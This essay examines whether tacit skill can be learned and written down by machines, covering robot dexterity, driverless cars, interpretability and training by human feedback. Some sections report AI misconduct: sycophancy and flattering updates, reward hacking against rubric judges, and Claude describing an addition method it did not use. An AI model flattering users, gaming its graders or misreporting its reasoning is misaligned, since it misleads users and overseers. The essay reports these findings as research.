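In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that humanoid robots will not become dexterous despite the money companies are spending to train them. His main objection is that the training data record what people see and how they move, but not what they feel. Scientific American quotes his prediction that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called closing the gap a "few-years-away problem".

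The results since then count against the objection for robots with simple grippers. π0.7 can fold a shirt using camera images and joint positions, without readings from touch sensors. The joint positions may give it a little information about touch, because a gripper that stops closing early has met something solid. Generalist concedes that touch matters during recording, saying that teleoperators move more slowly and less fluidly partly because they cannot feel the forces on the robot. People wearing its devices can feel what they are handling, which may improve their movements even if the recording does not capture what they feel.

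Five-fingered hands are harder to control than two-fingered grippers. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a Google DeepMind model that can control a whole humanoid, including a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements, and can make it tie knots. *Gemini Robotics 2*, a review of DeepMind's figures by the software company eesel AI, reports that the hand sealed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and completed a screwing task in 36%, while a two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time.

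Brooks would expect this, but a lack of touch is only one possible reason. A hand with 22 independent movements is harder to control than a gripper, with or without touch. A lack of touch also can't fully explain the humanoid's failures in the RoboColosseum test, since that robot had grippers and had to walk as well. Researchers could find out how much the lack of touch matters by training the same hand on the same demonstrations with and without touch-sensor readings.

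Another explanation is that robots have too few examples of any kind. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told The Robot Report of a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models, based on how long a person would need to read the text on the internet. Generalist's half a million hours come to about 57 years. The comparison is rough because an hour of handling objects and an hour of reading contain different information. GEN-1.5's success after one demonstration also suggests that a robot may not need as much data as a language model.

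Whatever role touch plays, robots have already learned some of what Collins called somatic tacit knowledge without anyone writing rules for it. Knowledge that belongs to a society is a different kind, and driving is a better test of whether machines can learn it.

### Driving among other people

Dreyfus thought computers could not drive because nobody could write down the instructions. Collins doubted that they could learn the local customs of traffic, which he thought people learn only by living in a society.

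Waymo's driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. City traffic is full of the situations Collins had in mind, such as a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb, so a machine can evidently cope with most of them without growing up in a society.

The cars still make mistakes that few human drivers would. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of them entered an active construction closure on a California freeway on 5 November 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated incidents of this kind and a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles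 barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them, the second time that year that safety problems had led it to halt freeway rides in California.

The failure looks like a gap in social knowledge, as Collins would predict, rather than a problem with steering or braking. When police hold back traffic, they drive slowly in front of it, and the lane beside them may be empty. Other drivers stay behind because they understand what the officers are doing and recognise their authority. But "do not overtake police who are holding back traffic" could also go in a driving manual, which makes it technical knowledge in Oakeshott's sense. The cars may have had too few examples of a rare event, or may have failed to detect the cones and signs, and the news reports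 do not establish which. A person who had never seen police do this could probably still work out what they wanted. Collins's view is more plausible for such rare cases than for driving in general.

It is also unclear how much these cars learned from human drivers. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), the Waymo researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale trained a network to copy human driving and found that even 30 million examples were not enough. The network improved when they altered some examples to make the car recover from a bad starting position and added penalties for events such as collisions. This is the remedy one would expect from the mathematics of drift. But the paper describes a research system from eight years ago, so it cannot show how much of the current cars' ability comes from imitation. Although Waymo's record is good evidence that a machine can drive in a city,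 it is much weaker evidence that a machine can learn to do so by copying people.

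## Can what a network has learned be put into words?

Robots that fold shirts show that a machine can acquire a skill without anyone writing its rules. Whether someone could write the rules afterwards matters to the dispute between Nyíri's two theses. If researchers can write down as rules what a network learned from examples, the weak traditionalist thesis becomes more plausible, because people could have stated that knowledge all along. The strong thesis becomes more plausible if every such restatement loses what made the network perform well.

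A trained network is easier to investigate than a cook because researchers can record all its internal activity, alter any part of it and run the same case again. They can also use its behaviour to teach people, or ask a language model to write down the network's rule.

### Reading the mechanism

Interpretability research tries to find out what computation happens inside a trained network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the whole method that one small network had learned for modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their network added numbers from 0 to 112 and wrapped round at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the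 others, so at that stage it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

The weights showed how. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

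sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so nine is 270° and five is 150°. The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are about −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, or two o'clock. The sum of 270° and 150° is 420°, which wraps round without a separate step because 420° and 60° are the same angle.

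The network then scores every possible answer by how closely its angle matches the result. With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart and would score almost the same, so the network uses five circles. Adding 1 moves the angle by 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 5, with 1 from each circle, while an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

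Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with those from the written formula reduced the error. The network's competence, learned entirely from examples, was therefore a rule that fits on half a page.

This result supports the weak thesis, but the case was an easy one because modular addition was already technical knowledge. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also notes that networks trained on this task may learn either the "Clock" method described above or a different one that researchers call "Pizza". Reading a network therefore reveals how that network does the task, but another network that gives the same answers may do it differently.

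### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models also learn arithmetic from examples, mixed in with everything else people write. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the activity inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that determined its last digit. An estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

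The component that handles a 6 and a 9 in sums was also active when the model completed the year in a journal citation, where the volume number and the journal's founding date imply the year of publication. Swapping it for the component that handles two 9s changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence of what Davies called a causal common factor. It also suits the question of skill better than the example of the Eiffel Tower's location, because the model was using an ability in a setting that nobody had labelled as addition.

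When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. The rule it stated therefore did not match the skill it had learned. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) warn more generally, in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, that the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer.

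The network could not report the method it used, much as the people Polanyi described do things in ways they cannot report. But the researchers were able to describe the network's method in words.

In March 2025, it took a few hours of human effort to understand the model's activity on a prompt of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review from July, reports that most detailed analyses still cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and that a large gap remains between these and explaining how a leading model reasons or plans. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book from October, identifies human labour as the main bottleneck and expects that models will have to do much of the interpreting of other models. So far, researchers have had their clearest successes with skills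 for which people already had rules. They have not shown that they could describe a good lawyer's sense of when to concede a point as clearly.

### Chess concepts for grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in its internal activity. A learner outside the tradition can evidently rediscover at least some of what chess players hand down to one another.

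AlphaZero also plays better than any person, so it may have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and searched for directions in its internal activity that separated the two. Each direction was a candidate concept. They then tested whether examples of each concept could teach an earlier, weaker version of the program to find the right moves in new positions, and discarded the 97.6% of candidates that failed. They also removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates because human games seemed to contain them already.

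Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in an experiment. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

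Together the four grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the sample was so small. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to rule this out.

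If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they did so without anyone telling them a rule or naming or describing a concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black to push a pawn, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. That explanation is clear, but it covers only one position. The researchers found it much harder to say what this solution had in common with others that used the same concept, and they warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept.

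Polanyi's medical student learned to hear a heart sound in much the same way, from cases that an expert had sorted. The experiment therefore supports the critics' view that examples can pass on what nobody has put into words. It gives less support to Nyíri's strong thesis, because a machine acquired the concepts through self-play and people then learned them in a few hours of study, an entirely different way of handing them down. However, the pupils had spent a lifetime in the human tradition of chess, and a beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

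### Can a model explain experts better than they can?

The builders of expert systems interviewed specialists because they had no other way to discover the rules. A language model can instead read what the specialists did and write down what it finds. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring in a preregistered study, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

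The study used 700 real online conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of American primary school. Each conversation ended with a mistake by the child, such as saying that Mike has ten cookies left after eating three of his four. Each was paired with the novice tutor's original reply and a reply that an expert wrote later. Researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors at length and turned their answers into a three-step framework. The tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it, selecting from a list of options at each step.

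The model, GPT-4o, produced its own accounts of how experts think. It did this without any conversations in one version, from 320 conversations in another, and in a third from the same conversations but in three steps, to match the framework. When the number of steps was not fixed, it produced eight, including identifying the mistake, acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions, encouraging another attempt and ending with praise.

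The researchers then recruited five groups of 100 people who had never tutored mathematics. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies, and four groups also received written guidance. Each person then replied to five new mistakes. The researchers excluded people who ignored instructions or failed an attention check, which left 456. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how much higher, on average, experts' replies to the same mistakes scored.

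| Guidance the novices received | People | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Model's account, written without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model's account from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Experts' own framework, from interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model's account from conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the model's unrestricted account closed the gap and did significantly better than every other group, scoring about half a point higher than those with the experts' framework. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o wrote the replies. The unrestricted account improved its scores by about a quarter of a point more than the experts' framework did, and its replies scored higher than the experts' own. The researchers conclude that experts know more than they can tell, as Polanyi held, and that a model can help put some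 of that knowledge into words.

The details support a more modest conclusion. Caring was the only measure on which novices given the model's account did clearly better than those given the experts' framework. They were not significantly better on usefulness. About 60% of their replies began with something like "Great job" or "Good try", which is easy to pick up from a list that says to start by acknowledging effort. The experts' framework also includes encouraging the student, but as one of about ten strategies to choose from. It reads like a scheme for classifying replies, and a novice with five replies to write needs something simpler.

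In a more damaging comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o two sets of general tips on correcting students, which two American colleges had published for tutors of any subject. Overall, the tips worked about as well as the model's account, which was drawn from 320 expert conversations. The tips did at least as well as the account on caring, the measure on which the account had beaten the experts' framework. The account did better than the tips on usefulness, but its lead over the experts' framework on that measure was not significant. Neither comparison shows that the account contained anything missing from both the interviews and the published advice.

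The scores are also a language model's ratings of replies and don't measure what any child learned. They agreed fairly well with the ratings of eight experienced tutors (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), though less well on usefulness alone (0.54), and the main findings held when other models did the scoring. With only one to three conversations, the model's account led to unstable results near or below the experts' level, but with many more it consistently led to better results. So the model did learn something from what the experts had written. Most of it was probably relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, which people could have stated if asked in a better way.

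### Describing a habit learned only by example

Researchers can also ask a network what it has learned. In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on examples of a habit without describing it. One model, for instance, learned to choose gambles over smaller, guaranteed rewards. When asked about its attitude to risk, it described itself as risk-seeking. Polanyi's subjects, who had learned to expect an electric shock after certain syllables, could not describe what they had learned.

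Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, looked for finer detail. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher total:

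total = weight₁ × attribute₁ + … + weight₅ × attribute₅

Researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weight that the character gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' answers correlated with the weights revealed by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and roughly zero, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. After the models practised reporting the weights of half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

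A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for less than a third of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.75 for a little over half. The models could therefore put a good deal of what they had learned into words, but far from all of it. The test was also favourable to them because there was a simple formula to find, so it does not show whether a model could report a habit that has no such formula.

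It is unclear whether the models produced these descriptions by examining themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated Betley's experiments while making only a very small change to a single layer of the network. This was enough for one model to describe itself as risk-seeking every time, and for another, trained to write insecure computer code, to report this habit 85% of the time. Adding one fixed pattern to the internal activity had nearly the same effect. The patterns for the two habits were almost unrelated, which counts against a general faculty of self-knowledge. Training a model to take risks may simply also train it to call itself a risk-taker. Even so, an accurate self-description puts what the model has learned into words, however the model produced it.

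The important difference is that Claude's account of its addition was wrong, while these accounts were partly right. One plausible reason is that people have written many explanations of how to add, which a model can repeat, but no text explains how Macbeth would choose a flat. Training may also help. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models often cannot explain their own workings until they are trained to, and that they then explain them more accurately than other models trained to explain the same workings.

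### From judgements to principles

Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that Arduin Findeis and colleagues published in 2024, applies a similar idea to human judgement. AI developers often collect pairs of answers to the same question and record which one a person preferred. Constitutional AI trains a model on principles that people wrote beforehand, whereas the inverse method looks for principles that would account for the recorded preferences. A language model proposes reasons for particular choices, such as a preference for the shorter answer. The program then groups similar proposals, tests how well each predicts the choices, and keeps a short list of the best. A language model then uses only this list to try to reproduce the original choices.

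A list of principles that passes this test is a usable summary of the judgements. It need not contain anyone's actual reasons, because several lists can fit the same choices. If the shorter answers in a collection are also the more accurate ones, a principle about length and a principle about accuracy will predict the choices equally well. The horse recogniser had the same problem, because watermarks and horses often appeared together in its training images.

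The regress of rules also applies here. "Prefer the more helpful answer" does not help a reader who cannot tell which answer is more helpful, and "ask probing questions" does little to help a tutor who does not know what would make a child think. These short lists work because the reader already has most of the competence. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first part of their study with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, the accounts it extracted did not improve its replies at all. Either it wrote poor accounts or it could not apply them, and the experiment does not show which.

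### The argument that no rules could capture what is valuable

Quan Cheng, in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that all such efforts must miss what matters most. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of rules that people can read and that describes what the model does with every input.
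3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are much weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities are exactly those that no rules capture.

Between the third and fourth steps of the argument, the meaning of "expert system" changes from every possible set of readable rules to the sets that engineers managed to write in a few decades, mostly from interviews. The failure of those programs shows that interviews were a poor way to find rules. It is no evidence about rules that might be recovered from a trained network, such as the one Nanda and colleagues found, which no interview would have produced.

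The conclusion also goes further than the premises. If no set of rules captures everything, both what the rules capture and what they leave out may be valuable. A tax calculation, for example, is useful even though anyone can read how it works.

Cheng's second argument does not depend on history. When Cook Ding carves an ox, the best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he just used, which in turn depends on the angle. Cheng calls this continuous coupling and holds that no number of separate if-then rules can represent it. But equations can represent coupled quantities. Polanyi's formula for the bicycle, for example, relates lean, speed and curvature for every value they can take. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools that fall short, yet the networks that are supposed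 to have escaped this limit run on digital computers, which store every number to a fixed number of digits and process it in separate steps.

The simplest objection is that a trained network is already an explicit procedure. Its weights are a finite list of numbers, and the instructions for using them are ordinary arithmetic. A person with enough paper and time could carry them out and get the same result as the computer. Cheng can correctly reply that nobody could read such a procedure, but the obstacle is then its length. Cheng wanted to show that tacit knowledge cannot, in principle, be written down, and explicitly rejected the idea that there is merely too much of it.

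The weaker claim that a readable account of a large network will have exceptions still holds. Cheng cites a mathematical result that any explanation much simpler than the model it describes must be wrong about some inputs. How much this matters depends on which inputs they are, and the theorem does not establish that.

### What "explicit" has to mean

Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things when they call knowledge explicit. They may mean that someone can write it down, that someone can read and understand it, or that a learner can use it to acquire the skill. Knowledge often meets some of these conditions but not all three.

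| Case | Written down? | Readable? | Usable by a learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large language model | Yes | No | By a computer, but not by a person |
| Trigonometric method for modular addition | Yes | Yes | Yes, though ordinary addition is easier |
| Polanyi's formula for cycling | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Yes, as lists of numbers | No | Probably, through solved puzzles |
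| Tutoring steps drawn from experts' replies | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least for encouraging the child |

Oakeshott's definition of technical knowledge treats what people can formulate and what they can learn from a book as the same thing. For a human student they usually are, or seem to be. A network's weights fit both descriptions for a computer but neither for a person, because no one can learn anything by heart from billions of numbers.

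If it is enough that knowledge can be written down, the weak thesis is true of everything a digital network can do. Writing down the weights has a practical effect, because an engineer can copy them to another machine, which can then do whatever the first one could, without practice or contact with anyone who has the skill. Oakeshott did not foresee that practical knowledge could be passed on as a file. But the file does not help people who want to understand a practice or teach it to their children. For them, the weak thesis holds only if the knowledge can be written as rules they can read and use. The evidence that it can comes from arithmetic, simple preferences and some fairly obvious advice about tutoring.

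The strong thesis does not concern cases like these, but researchers could test it on law by having a model extract written principles from a court's past decisions. They would give the principles to one group of law students and the decisions to another, then ask both to predict how the court will rule in new cases. If the students with the principles predicted just as well, and continued to as the court's views changed, the result would seriously weaken the strong thesis.

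## Is training by human feedback a kind of apprenticeship?

An apprentice learns from a master's example and from the master's reactions to the apprentice's own attempts. Training by human feedback gives a language model something like those reactions. The model writes several answers, people say which they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. The people don't have to explain their choices, so the method could pass on judgement that nobody has put into words. But they rarely do the work they are judging, and much of the training happens without them.

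### From rankings to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to requests such as "Write a story about a wise frog". The developers trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 requests.
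2. For about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by models from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs in which one answer beat another.
3. The developers used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score.
4. The first model then practised on about 31,000 requests. The reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

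The reward model turns two scores into a prediction of which answer a contractor would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the contractor prefers A. The chance is 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and 88% if it scores two points higher. When the contractor chose B, training narrows the gap.

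The reward model only estimates what the contractors would say, and a model that pursues its score too hard may find answers that it overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the model that had learned from the demonstrations:

adjusted score = reward − 0.02 × ln(P_new ÷ P_start)

P_new is the probability the model now gives an answer, and P_start is the probability the starting model gave it. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long and each token has become 1.5 times as likely. The logarithm of P_new / P_start is then 100 × 0.405, or 40.5, and the answer loses about 0.8 points.

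Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Developers have since changed much of the training method. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers still begin with demonstrations, but many have dropped the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs. Some developers also add a stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers.

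### What an apprentice gets

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* argues for the analogy with a table that matches the stages of apprenticeship to those of training. Watching the master corresponds to pretraining on text, the apprentice's attempts to the network's output, the master's "Wrong" to the calculated error, and a sudden insight to a sharp drop in that error. Afterwards, neither the apprentice nor anyone inspecting the network can explain the skill.

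The master in this table is a body of text. The people who wrote it never see the network's guesses, and training penalizes the network for predicting a different word even when that word would have done just as well. Feedback-based training fits the middle of the table better, because somebody judges what the model wrote.

Oakeshott and Polanyi are more specific about what an apprentice needs. The table compares their account with what InstructGPT received.

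| What an apprentice gets | What InstructGPT got |
|---|---|
| Continuous contact with someone practising the craft | Written answers to imitate, then scores from another network |
| Correction in the middle of the work | One score for each finished answer |
| An authority to trust before understanding its reasons | A score that changed its weights, within limits set by the penalty |
| Independence once the master is satisfied | Use by customers, with no contractor present |

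Training by human feedback most resembles apprenticeship in that the learner can go beyond the examples it was given. More than 96% of the training requests were in English, yet InstructGPT could write a story in French and answer questions about computer code. Contractors who had taken no part in the training preferred its answers to GPT-3's about as often as those who had. The model had evidently learned something more general than the answers it had seen, although the researchers picked the French and coding examples by hand, and it often replied in English to requests in other languages.

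The comparison with apprenticeship is weaker when it comes to correction. A cook who sees an apprentice burning the onions can say so or turn down the heat, whereas a low ranking shows only that a response was judged worse than another. A newer method called on-policy distillation gives more detailed correction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes how a student model writes a text and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every point. This resembles the method of Ross and colleagues, in which an expert labelled each situation the learner had reached, except that the expert is now another network.

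Polanyi's apprentice submits to the master's authority on trust and may later question it. A model has no such choice, because training changes its weights whether or not its answer deserved the score. The developers added the penalty as a precaution because they expected the reward model to misjudge some answers.

### The people who judge

A rater is more like a diner than a master cook teaching an apprentice. InstructGPT's contractors did write demonstrations, but they judged many kinds of writing, including stories, summaries and advice. They usually skipped requests that needed expertise they lacked, and they could not see how a customer would use an answer.

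A diner's judgement can still be practical knowledge. People may rightly prefer one answer to another without being able to say why, much as they recognise a face. Rankings capture such judgements without asking for reasons, which is the best argument for calling training by human feedback an apprenticeship. But rankings pass on a standard of taste, and the model has to learn by trial and error how to meet it.

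Developers also tell raters what to look for. Ouyang and colleagues gave the people who judged the finished models written definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless answers, with examples. They told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. Raters were to favour the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. These instructions are technical knowledge in Oakeshott's sense, because a newcomer could learn them by reading.

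The regress of rules recurs in the guidelines, which do not specify how much counts as "much more helpful". For borderline cases, they tell raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from an assistant, and they end by recommending "your best judgment".

The researchers dealt with this partly through personal contact. They selected contractors whose rankings tended to match their own and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The contractors' training was therefore quite close to an apprenticeship, but the model was trained only on the results.

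Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. (The match with the 73% in the formula is a coincidence.) Usually only one person judged each comparison, so nobody could tell which choices other raters would have disputed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists culture, expertise and fatigue among the reasons ratings vary, and notes that raters may favour longer answers or fluent but wrong ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical rater, not just a careless few, judges similar requests inconsistently.

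Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same scoring guide to grade 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually accept no less than 0.40, their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention-deficit disorder.

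Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists graded differently because they had different priorities, not simply because they made mistakes. One outlook put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and another gave more weight to culture. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such differences are. But any of them could have trained a pupil in a coherent way of working, whereas averaging their grades produces a standard that none of them follows.

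*Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise argues that disagreement between raters can reflect different values, and that the usual practice of pooling their judgements hides this. If half the raters firmly prefer a directive answer and half prefer a gentler one, the scores that best fit their choices are equal, just as they would be if no rater had a preference. An apprentice who worked under several masters would at least know what each of them wanted.

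### Learning to please the judge

A model that learns from approval may learn to win approval without getting better at the work. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

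Human ratings can encourage a model to agree with users' mistakes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. A rater may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake.

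The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less common on the rest. Optimising for ratings can therefore make a model more likely to correct people, if the raters reward correction.

Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Yang and colleagues measured it after each stage of training in three open models, using tests of factual questions, opinions and personal advice. Once the models had learned from demonstrations, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after training on preferences. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise after the demonstrations, almost 12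 points on the opinion test, came in a later stage that used checked answers.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Models that had only been pretrained already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Versions from later in training gave up the correct answer more often. When the released models had little confidence in it, they usually abandoned it more than half the time.

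This change, too, was already present after the models had learned from demonstrations. Training on preferences then reduced it in one family of models, while in another it grew at every stage. But Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models gave up correct answers more often than later versions did. They followed each answer with increasingly forceful arguments, while Yao and colleagues objected without giving an argument.

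Both studies used fairly small models. Models trained on other people's ratings may also have written some of the demonstrations, which could then have transmitted those ratings indirectly. But the results make it hard to blame the judges alone. A model that imitates thousands of accommodating replies may learn to give way, just as an apprentice may pick up a master's bad habits.

### Do rubrics bring technique back?

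A program can check a calculation or a piece of code, but not medical advice or an essay. For requests that a program can't check, many developers now use a rubric, a written list of criteria for a particular request. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, also describes developers combining rubrics with answers checked by a program.

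A rubric is an attempt to write down what a good judge looks for, so it brings technical knowledge back into the judging. It also lets people inspect the standard, which a reward model's weights do not. Recent experiments show that judging by rubric can go wrong.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI judge. They then had three leading models check whether each trained model had met the criteria it was newly credited with meeting. With the weak judge, all three rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% later. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With the strong judge, the share rejected by all three stayed between 15% and 21%.

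A better judge did not solve the whole problem, because the rubric left out some of what makes an answer good. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar failure to the way rubrics add up points. Suppose a medical rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the user to seek emergency care. An answer that meets this criterion and 14 others scores 15, while one that omits it but meets 18 others scores 18, even though the user could die without that advice.

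In the experiment, training a small model on rubrics raised its score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria it was trained on. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the answer got the main decision right for that user. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

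This looks like Ryle's stupid chess player, who knows the maxims but not which one matters now. A Rationalist could reply that the rubric was badly written, and the researchers improved it. They grouped related criteria so that an answer earned credit only by meeting a whole group, and they added conditions that cancelled the credit, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 36.8 with no loss on the rubric, but remained well below the untrained model's. A model trained simply to imitate example answers from the same collection scored higher than the untrained one. An AI model did the final scoring, so these figures don't establish clinical quality, but they suggest that good examples conveyed a sense of priority that the list of criteria did not.

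A model graded against a rubric does not become a list of rules, however. It learns from its scores which ways of answering score well, and it does not consult the rubric when it answers. The same holds when a program checks its work. A test can establish that code runs correctly without saying how to write it, so the model must still find a method through practice. In both cases the grading relies on technical knowledge, but what the model learns may remain unwritten. Whether such learning needs a human judge is a separate question.

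### What a teacher passes on without knowing it

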